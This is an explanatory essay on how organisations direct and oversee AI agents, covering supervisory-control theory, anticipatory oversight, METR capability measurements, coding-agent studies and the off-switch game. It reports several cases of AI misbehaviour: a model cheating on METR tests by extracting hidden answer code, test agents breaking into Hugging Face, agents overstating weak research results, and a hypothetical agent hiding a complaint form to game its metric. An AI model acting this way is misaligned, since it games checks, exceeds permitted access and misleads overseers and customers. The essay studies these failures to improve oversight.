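# Human direction and oversight of highly capable AI systems in organisations

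## What it means to direct and oversee an AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Organisations now give agents work that would take a skilled person hours, and they generally keep people in charge of the goals, the checks and the final decisions. People usually call this "human oversight" or "keeping a human in the loop", but both terms cover several different jobs.

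Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances online gives an agent the task of reducing customer complaints. The agent can read the support mailbox and order records, write to customers, pay refunds and edit the help pages. It sorts last year's complaints by cause, finds that late deliveries caused many of them, and draws up a list of changes. It could warn customers earlier about delays or pay refunds faster. It could also reduce the number of complaints by moving the complaint form to a page that few customers find.

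People can be involved in this work at five points. Someone at the company chooses the goal and decides whether "fewer complaints" means fewer messages or fewer unhappy customers. Someone may review the agent's plan and approve it before the agent acts. While the agent works, someone may monitor what it sends and what it pays out. Someone judges the result at the end of the quarter, and someone has to answer for the hidden complaint form if a newspaper finds it.

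*Direction* means deciding what an AI system is to achieve, within what limits, and what counts as done. Here it includes the choice of goal, a cap on refunds and perhaps a rule against moving the complaint form. *Oversight*, or supervision, means watching, checking, stopping or correcting what the system does, and the overseer is the person whose job that is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight similarly, as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour.

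*Judgement* is deciding what matters, how much it matters and therefore what to do, given the facts and predictions. The agent may forecast that faster refunds will cut complaints by a tenth and cost €200,000 a year, but deciding whether that is worthwhile takes judgement. *Delegation* is handing over a task together with the authority to carry it out. A company that lets the agent pay refunds, rather than only draft them, has delegated the task. *Accountability* is the obligation to explain an outcome, put it right and bear the consequences. The company is both the *principal*, on whose behalf the agent works, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the developer who built it.

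In a small firm one person may do all of this. In a large one the jobs are split among different people, and some can end up assigned to nobody. Dan Leiva, who advises executives on AI, complains in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that companies announce a human in the loop without giving that human any authority. He recommends naming a specific person who is responsible for the decision and can halt the system without being penalised, because nobody will halt it if they are punished for doing so.

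### Sheridan's five functions

Most of these jobs are older than AI agents. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people work with automated machinery, described what happens when a person stops operating a process directly and begins to supervise a machine that operates it. He called this supervisory control, and he divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, carry over to agents:

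1. *Plan*: decide, before the machine starts, what task it is to do and how.
2. *Teach*: give the machine the plan, which with an agent means configuring it and writing its instructions.
3. *Monitor*: follow the automatic work as it unfolds, looking for deviations and failures.
4. *Intervene*: step in when the work requires it.
5. *Learn*: take from each run what to do better in the next.

In the appliance company, the head of customer service might decide in January to tackle delivery complaints, then write the instructions and set the refund cap. They might review the outgoing messages each week, stop a batch that promises delivery dates the warehouse cannot meet, and rewrite the instructions in April to prevent a repeat. Sheridan's list covers what a supervisor does, but not who answers for the outcome.

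Monitoring is the weakest part of oversight because supervisors' attention drifts and they come to see oddities as normal. Even for diligent supervisors, the more a process runs by itself, the harder it is to watch closely without giving up the independence that made it worth automating. Baum and colleagues conclude that effective supervision shifts to planning and teaching before the work and learning after it. They find the same pattern in Peter Drucker's advice to managers to set the goals and constraints, leave the subordinate alone during the work, and assess the performance at the end.

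Neither model fits an agent exactly. Sheridan had in mind physical systems with a clear ground truth, such as whether a valve is open or shut. It is much harder to tell whether a customer has been given an excuse instead of help. Drucker's subordinate has absorbed much about the firm that nobody wrote down, and the manager can ask her whether she sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that a manager cannot rely on either of these with an agent. A principal therefore has to spell out in advance the plans and values that a human colleague would have picked up, in a form that the agent can follow and the principal can later check.

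### Three arrangements of human involvement

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an action or decision before it takes effect. The complaints agent, for example, drafts a refund and waits for approval. People also use the phrase more loosely, and Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three separate origins. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses serve as further training data. The weapons sense is the closest to what companies promise when they say that a human approves what an agent does.

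With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, told TechTarget that the company uses both in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight for its internal agents. In-the-loop agents are designed to require a human signature for the transactions they initiate, based on criteria such as legal review, regulation and ethics. As trust grows, Cognizant is letting agents make more decisions by themselves, with ways to bring in a person when a transaction looks out of scope. Another agent often flags these transactions. This saves a lot of human attention, but the person on the loop then sees only what a second AI system has selected, so the quality of the oversight depends on that selection.

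Both arrangements are reactive, because the person responds to something the agent has done or is about to do. Baum and colleagues think this stops working well for agents that produce long streams of small actions. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves each item, she is effectively doing her own correspondence again, but if she only reviews the totals once a month, she learns too late that the agent has been curt with journalists or careless with unpublished results. The complaints agent's overseer would be in the same position.

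*Anticipatory oversight* means setting a system's rules, its limits and the conditions under which it must stop and ask, before it acts. Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda. The principal writes it, the agent plans and acts within it, and the principal then inspects the logs and the agent's stated justifications and revises the agenda for the next round. The complaints agent's agenda might cap refunds at €150, forbid any change that makes complaining harder, and require a person to handle any message that mentions an injury. Handing a case to a person under conditions set beforehand is *escalation*. The other two arrangements also apply at this point, because the agenda specifies when somebody must approve or intervene.

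The case for this third arrangement is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues name four places where the arrangement can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The agenda may leave something out, such as a rule against hiding a complaint form, because its writer never imagined that happening. It may lose its meaning when translated into the agent's configuration. The agent may not follow it, and the person who later reads the logs may miss the breach.

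A single task can call for all three. Leiva sorts decisions into those an agent can take by rule, such as routing parcels; exceptions it flags for a person to review, such as an odd return; and those that law or ethics requires a human to decide. Under this scheme, the complaints agent would send its delivery notices unsupervised within written limits, pass unusual refunds to a clerk, and leave a lawyer to answer a customer who threatens to sue. Mitchell and colleagues insist that a person's presence does not amount to reliable oversight. The clerk or the lawyer may not look properly, and people who must approve one prompt after another tend to stop reading them.

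### How capable the systems are, and how far organisations use them

The best-known measure of how much work an agent can do alone comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable, since one with a horizon of 16 hours fails at about half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours.

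In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When it released this set of tasks in January, METR (2026) acknowledged that the set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

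The human times used in the measurement are also rough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for this uncertainty. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon would become 7 or 37 hours.

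Newer models have brought a different problem, cheating on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same test software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Such cheating, like an agent's hiding the complaint form, improves the score but leaves the work undone. The measured horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts that no single figure could represent the model's ability.

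In November METR published an update with more open-ended and much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

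Success rates inside companies are lower than one would expect from the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the research organisation Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

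Naam makes this criticism most forcefully in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using a stricter test that requires success 80% of the time, he finds that agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, more than thirty times shorter than benchmark scores would imply. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Still, OpenAI's and Epoch's results point in the same direction as his, and a company that plans its oversight around the 16-hour figure would probably check too little.

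Adoption is running ahead of measurable returns. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between May and June 2026, according to Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA*. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), reports that 40% of the respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents attributed any effect on earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as the year before, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive. These are respondents' own impressions, and the earnings question covered every kind of AI, so the survey cannot show whether agents in particular raise earnings. Governance also seems to be lagging. In a Deloitte report that TechTarget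 cites, 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, and 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing them.

### Two kinds of reason for keeping people involved

One reason to keep a person involved is that the system may make mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on this reason. They argue that agents take wrong actions that can be harmful or irreversible, that reviewing the finished output does not reliably catch these actions, and that no test beforehand can cover every sequence of steps. This reason weakens as the system improves. If the complaints agent stopped misreading orders, the company would have less reason to pay a clerk to check its refunds.

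The other reason, based on authority, is that someone must have the right to decide and be answerable for the decision. This reason does not depend on error. Even if the company's agent never misread an order and forecast every cost correctly, the company would still have to decide whether fewer complaints are worth €200,000 a year, and someone would still have to answer to the customers or shareholders who thought the company chose wrongly. Baum and colleagues hold that the principal owes such an answer regardless of fault, because she had the chance to take precautions before the agent began.

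People who run agents tend to give two reasons for human oversight together, that agents make mistakes and that people are responsible for the results. Mike Kazmier, head of AI at the software group Banyan, told TechTarget that there was no chance of companies letting AI run entirely by itself, because agents are like brilliant five-year-olds who now and then run in front of a car. That reason would no longer apply if an agent never made such mistakes. He also said that the person using the tool is still responsible for what it produces. Better behaviour from the agent would not change that responsibility.

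## Why a capable system still needs people to set its goals

People who instruct an agent rarely mention everything they care about. A head of customer service who asks for fewer complaints also wants honest answers, reasonable costs and returning customers, and would find it odd to have to say so. A more capable agent will make fewer mistakes in carrying out the instruction, but it still has to get what the instruction leaves out from somewhere else.

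### Incomplete instructions

Suppose the appliance company has 20,000 unhappy customers a year. Half of them file a complaint, and the company puts half of those complaints right. It now tells the agent to reduce the number of complaints. That number equals the number of unhappy customers multiplied by the share who file, so the agent can succeed by lowering either. Faster refunds would reduce the number of unhappy customers by a tenth. Moving the complaint form to a page that few people find would reduce the share who file from 50% to 30%.

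| | No change | Faster refunds | Hidden form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy customers | 20,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Share who file | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Complaints | 10,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Complaints put right | 5,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Customers left unhappy | 15,000 | 13,500 | 17,000 |
| Yearly cost | – | €200,000 | almost nothing |

Hiding the form reduces complaints four times as much as paying refunds faster. But it also leaves 2,000 more customers unhappy than doing nothing would, because they never reach the staff who could have helped them. An agent that chose to hide the form would have made no arithmetic or forecasting error. A more capable agent might be more likely to find this option, since it can search through more options.

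If the company forbade the agent to move the form, the agent could make the form ask for a serial number from the underside of the oven, with much the same effect. The company could instead change the target to the number of unhappy customers, but it cannot count those directly, which is why it counted complaints. A satisfaction survey would probably be a better stand-in, as long as the agent did not choose whom to survey.

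Companies have the same difficulty with each other. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what each side must do in every situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation and bargaining over the unlikely ones costs more than it saves. They work anyway because law and custom supply many of the missing terms. If the company had paid a call centre to reduce complaints and the call centre had stopped answering the phone, a court might well decide that the contract implied a duty to answer it. The call centre's manager would already understand this, because she has rung complaint lines herself and knows what they are for.

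Designing a reward for an AI system resembles writing such a contract. A reward is the score that developers use in training to strengthen some behaviour and weaken the rest. It covers only what its designers thought of and could measure. The call centre's manager uses her own experience to fill the gaps in her contract, and the courts back the contract. With an AI system, somebody has to arrange for the gaps to be filled. The developer can do this through training, the deployer can write rules, or the agent can stop and ask a person.

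Current models learn a lot of this in training, from an enormous amount of human writing that includes plenty about how decent companies treat their customers. A good model would probably object to the hidden form if asked about it. It is less certain that this knowledge governs what an agent does while pursuing a score. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

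The comparison with contracts has a limit. Baum and colleagues point out that the economic theory of delegation assumes an agent with its own interests, which the principal brings into line through incentives. A call centre, for example, wants to be paid and to keep the client. An AI agent may depart from the principal's wishes because training left it with unwanted dispositions, which a penalty clause will not correct.

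### Proximal and distal reasons

A *proximal reason* is close to a single action, such as braking now, sending this draft or declining this meeting. A *distal reason* is broader and further from the action, such as a plan, a value or a duty that comes with a job. Baum and colleagues take the distinction from the philosophers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. Mecacci's example is a self-driving car that slows, merges and yields exactly when it should, yet fails to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

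A system *tracks* a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. This gives a rough test for the complaints agent. Suppose the company stopped caring whether customers bought from it again. If the agent would behave exactly as it does now, it was never tracking the company's interest in keeping customers, even if it wrote to them politely.

An agent can pass this test for proximal reasons and fail it for distal ones because the failure may lie in the pattern of its actions rather than in any single one. Suppose the research-group head's secretary agent declines several meetings over a week, each for a sound reason: the slot is taken, the topic is peripheral, or she does not know the person. Most of the declined requests come from students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked. She regards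 mentoring as one of her main duties and would reject this pattern if she saw it. Similarly, the agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each had a good reason to ask for it, and so circulate confidential work far more widely than she would allow.

A reviewer who checked these actions one at a time would find nothing to correct. To find the problem, the reviewer would have to look at the whole week and know that the head of the group gives students priority over journalists. Such priorities therefore belong in the normative agenda she writes beforehand.

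She cannot state all her reasons. Suppose she tells the agent to decline unsolicited media requests, and an old collaborator then writes to her as a journalist. She would want to answer him. She could add an exception for collaborators, but some later case would call for an exception to that. Baum and colleagues think the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another, so no finite set of rules captures all her reasons. They adopt this as a working assumption and would give it up if repeated revision settled on a stable set of rules. For now, the agenda need only contain what she can make explicit.

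An agent can fill many of the remaining gaps if it knows that she supervises students, belongs to an institution with a confidentiality policy, and has a contract with a funder. But these roles don't tell it what to do when they conflict, for example when a student urgently needs her time on the day the funder expects a report. She has not yet decided which should come first, so even a very skilled agent can't find the answer in her files.

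### Proposing a goal and having the right to choose it

The claim that only people can set goals may mean that a system could not work out what an organisation ought to aim at. It may also mean that a system would not be entitled to choose.

The claim that AI systems lack the ability to set goals is already weak. An agent can read a company's records, forecast the effects of different plans and draft a strategy, and some of its suggestions will be ones the managers had missed. Its drafts may still be poor, but better models tend to reduce faults of this kind.

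Standing matters because the people with a stake in an organisation want different things. In the example above, faster refunds cost €200,000 and leave 1,500 fewer customers unhappy, or about €133 per customer. The owners may prefer to keep the money. The warehouse staff may want it spent on another shift, since they are working overtime and late deliveries cause many of the complaints. Customers want their refunds. The public has an interest in an easy complaint process because complaints can reveal that an oven is dangerous. The agent could estimate what each group gains and loses, but combining the estimates into a decision requires choosing how much weight to give each group, and any choice favours some groups over others.

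Human decision-makers have no formula for this either, but a board of directors has a recognised position. The owners appointed it and can remove it, and the law restricts what it may do to customers, staff and the public. Baum and colleagues likewise tie an agent's goals to a principal's roles, partly to answer a worry raised by the philosopher Veluwenkamp. If a system followed reasons that apply to everybody, such as making the world better, it would not be following any particular person's reasons, so its behaviour would give no grounds for holding one person responsible rather than another. Their answer works only where a principal holds such a role. They also accept that two careful and well-meaning principals could write different instructions for the same job, and conclude that others must be able to challenge what a principal has written.

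People confer standing, though, and they could confer it on a machine. A board could authorise an agent to set the service goals for the coming year, much as it might let a fund manager invest the company's reserves within a mandate. The board would still have chosen to delegate the decision and could take the authority back, so people would keep the final say over the goals. They have that final say because of law and politics, which people can change, rather than because of a permanent limit on what machines can do.

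A more practical objection is that people may adopt whatever the system drafts. An agent might prepare the annual plan with its recommended option at the top, and the board might approve it in ten minutes. The board would keep *formal authority*, the right to decide, but much of the *real authority*, actual control over what the company does, would have passed to the agent that selected and described the options. This seems likely to happen in some organisations. It would not entitle the agent to choose, but it would make the board's signature poor evidence that people set the goal. To set it themselves, board members would have to know enough about the subject to reject a bad draft and to notice when a good option was missing.

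### How people and a coding agent divide the decisions

Software development offers some evidence of how much people decide in practice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The decisions covered planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution (such as which files to change and what code to write).

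On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four rounds, and Claude took around ten actions per user message. It took about eight where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Anthropic also had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert. Claude considered how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating did not depend on job titles. An accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spots the month-end case it gets wrong.

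The main measure of results was *verified success*. The model had to judge that the user achieved their goal, and the transcript had to contain at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code.

| | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Troubled sessions abandoned | 19% | about 5–7% |

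These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users. Each message from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Occupation made less difference. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26%.

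This suggests that people directing an agent need a working knowledge of the problem more than the ability to write the code themselves. This is relevant to the board that approves a draft in ten minutes, because people who know little about a task appear to get less from the agent and to give up more often when something goes wrong.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product and analysed its own data, and a model did all the rating. The model rated the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic could not see whether anybody later used the code. It also left out non-interactive use, where no person exchanges messages with the agent as it works. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity, and people may well make fewer of the decisions there.

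The 70% figure also describes only who made the planning decisions. Claude might have planned some of those sessions just as well by itself. Anthropic suggests tracking whether expertise starts to make less difference to success over time, which would probably mean that models are beginning to supply the judgement that users now bring.

### AI research as a test case

If machines take over goal-setting in any field, AI research is likely to be one of the first. AI companies have the most capable models, a strong commercial motive to use them, and staff who know how.

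In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

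OpenAI supports this with a breakdown of what its agents write, in which high-level planning is still a very small fraction of the output. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an agent could have a large influence on plans without writing much about them. A decision about what to work on next year can fit on a page, while the code that follows from it runs to many thousands of lines. The record of interventions is stronger evidence. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

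Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would identify a problem, determine what needs doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involvement.

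In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. A person who leads a project usually has a large say in its purpose, but when Claude leads at level 4, a person still supplies the purpose in the prompt. The index therefore shows that Claude rapidly took over execution and some smaller planning decisions, but not that it chose the direction of a quarter of Anthropic's research.

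Outsiders can check little of this. A Claude-based agent sorted the roughly 15,000 tasks behind the index, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an outside view based on extensive access. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

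*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent experiment on what agents do when they have to make research decisions themselves. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and full web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

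The agents did all of the engineering without human help, and the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had understood the questions, and their initial proposals closely resembled the directions the original authors had taken. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance, and responded to the criticism mostly by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

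The agents were fairly good at proposing a goal but poor at deciding what would count as reaching it. Both tasks are part of direction, which suggests that machines may take over some parts of direction before others. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all of the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question, although Kirgis and colleagues consider the agents' papers unambiguously poor. Newer models have since come out, and the team plans to test them. More importantly for the argument about goals, every failure in the experiment was a failure of ability, which a future agent might avoid.

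### The dispute over how long people will direct the work

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity and other general technologies did, and that people can keep control of it. They expect that as AI automates more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do. They compare specifying tasks to outsourcing software development, where describing exactly what one wants is a surprisingly large part of the effort.

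Others expect the directing to be automated too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic does not consider this inevitable, but thinks it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. A system that could develop its successor by itself would have to do a research manager's work, which includes choosing problems, dividing up computing power and ending unproductive projects.

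Anthropic takes a position in between. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic thinks unlikely. In the second, AI systems keep making work more efficient while people retain control of its direction, and a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full self-improvement. Anthropic sees itself on the second path, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than the title of Anthropic's essay suggests, though Anthropic expects far larger effects than they do.

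Some of what the companies report fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. At Anthropic, Claude now writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of its researchers' effort. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is also consistent with the prediction, but Narayanan and Kapoor both took part in it, so it is not independent support.

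People who expect faster automation can explain the same facts differently. A company gains most by automating its bottleneck, so the time people now spend reviewing code may only show which job developers will try to automate next. The index's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes this explanation hard to dismiss, even if the index is only roughly accurate.

There is not yet enough evidence to decide between them. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concluded that existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that almost all of it came from what companies chose to release. Figures published since then have added much detail, but most still come from the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be weaker if agents began to pass tests like that of Kirgis and colleagues, or if expertise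 no longer affected people's success with coding agents. If both results hold for several more generations of models, the forecasts of full automation within a few years would look doubtful.

Neither outcome would settle who is entitled to choose the goals. OpenAI writes that any decision on whether and how to proceed towards self-improving AI must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". Even if an automated researcher made an excellent case for training its successor, the people affected would still have a claim to a say in the decision.

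## When a less capable supervisor improves a more capable system's decisions

People may have a right to a say in a decision even if their input doesn't improve it. Companies that have people check an agent's work usually also want the check to improve the results. As agents get better, it becomes less obvious why human checks would do this. For example, the clerk who approves the complaints agent's refunds may write worse letters than the agent and know less about the orders.

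The clerk can still help by knowing something the agent does not, such as what the company would want in an unusual case. A few simple models show how much that knowledge improves decisions, and when a reviewer's mistakes cancel out the improvement.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when a machine would have reason to let a person switch it off. Its model has one person, one system and one possible action. The system can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the system off.

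Let U be the value of the action to the person, who is the principal here. U is negative if the action does harm, and switching off is worth 0. The system does not know U, but it assigns a probability to each value U might take, and E[U] is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. A system that decides alone will act if E[U] is above zero and otherwise do nothing, so its decision is worth max(E[U], 0), the larger of the two.

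Now suppose the person knows U and allows the action only when U is positive. The result is worth U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, which is max(U, 0). Its average over all the possibilities is E[max(U, 0)], and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is never smaller than the right. In every possible case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the action could turn out either good or bad, the left side is strictly larger, because the person decides knowing which case has come up, while the system has to decide based on the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

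The inequality holds even if the system is 99% sure that the action is good, and even if the person is worse than the system at everything except knowing U. But it rests on strong assumptions. The system must be trying to maximise the person's U rather than a target of its own. The person must know U and act on it, and asking her must have no downside. Her decision must also be the only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the system might disable the switch, consult them and decide for itself.

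### A worked example

Suppose the complaints agent proposes changes to the company's order system. In this invented example, each change gains the company €10,000 with probability 0.8 and loses it €30,000 with probability 0.2. If the agent makes every change it proposes, the average gain per proposed change is 0.8 × €10,000 − 0.2 × €30,000 = €2,000. A perfect reviewer would stop all the bad changes and no good ones, raising the average to 0.8 × €10,000 = €8,000.

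A reviewer who rejects good decisions and approves bad ones at the same rate r keeps a share 1 − r of the gains and lets through a share r of the losses. The average is then 8(1 − r) − 6r, or 8 − 14r, which is above 2 only if r is below about 43%. A reviewer who tossed a coin would lower the average to 1.

Reviewers who approve most of what they see have a different pattern of errors. Suppose one stops 3% of the good changes and 13.6% of the bad ones, the latter rate taken from an experiment on people supervising agents. The average becomes 0.97 × 8 − 0.864 × 6, or about 2.6, so she helps a little.

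Next, suppose the agent improves until only 1% of its changes are bad. Finally, suppose the rate is still 1% but each bad change loses 3,000, perhaps because it deletes the company's customer records.

| Average value of a proposed change | 20% bad, loss of 30 | 1% bad, loss of 30 | 1% bad, loss of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | 2 | 9.6 | −20.1 |
| Weak reviewer | 2.6 | 9.3 | −16.3 |
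| Perfect reviewer | 8 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| No changes at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weak reviewer is useful only while the losses she prevents exceed the gains she blocks. As bad changes become rarer, she has fewer losses to prevent and more good changes to block by mistake. If a bad change costs 30, she does more harm than good when fewer than about 7% of changes are bad. In the middle column, even a perfect reviewer adds only 0.3 (€300) per change, so review would lose money if it took more than €300 of staff time per change.

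In the last column, the weak reviewer is again worth having, but the company would do better to reject every change than to rely on her. She would have to catch more than about 68% of the bad changes for it to make sense to let the agent propose any. A perfect reviewer would be worth 30 per change.

The agent is equally reliable in the last two columns, so the company cannot use its error rate alone to decide whether to review its work. As systems improve, routine review can come to cost more than it saves, but rare actions that could do great damage still need good review. The company therefore has to know which actions could lose it €3 million, which may be difficult.

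### Reviewers who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for people who make mistakes, but assume they make fewer when more is at stake. In their formula, the person allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 10, a reviewer in the first column would wrongly stop 27% of the good changes but let through fewer than 5% of the bad ones, and the average would be about 5.6. If a bad change lost 3,000, she would almost never allow one.

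This probably overestimates people who supervise agents. A reviewer is more careful about a dangerous command only if she notices that it is dangerous. If she approves commands without reading them, she is as likely to miss a loss of 3,000 as a loss of 30.

The formula does show what makes deferring worthwhile. Suppose the system's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting for the person, compared with the best it can do alone, is then

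Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrides what the system would have done alone. The first term is large when the system is uncertain and the person can tell good actions from bad ones. The second is the loss the system would incur if her interventions were random. If Δ is negative, the system does better without her. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler does not, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

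Designing systems to be very unsure of what people want can also make them less useful. In the paper's simulations, a system more uncertain than the evidence warranted produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### The cost of obedience

The off-switch game lets a person veto one action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) looks at a person who gives a series of orders. She knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing. A system that always obeys will copy her mistakes, but one that treats the orders as evidence of what she wants can learn from all of them and disregard one that does not fit. If a manager tells the complaints agent to pay 50 refunds within 2 days and the next within 20, the agent might reasonably suspect a typo.

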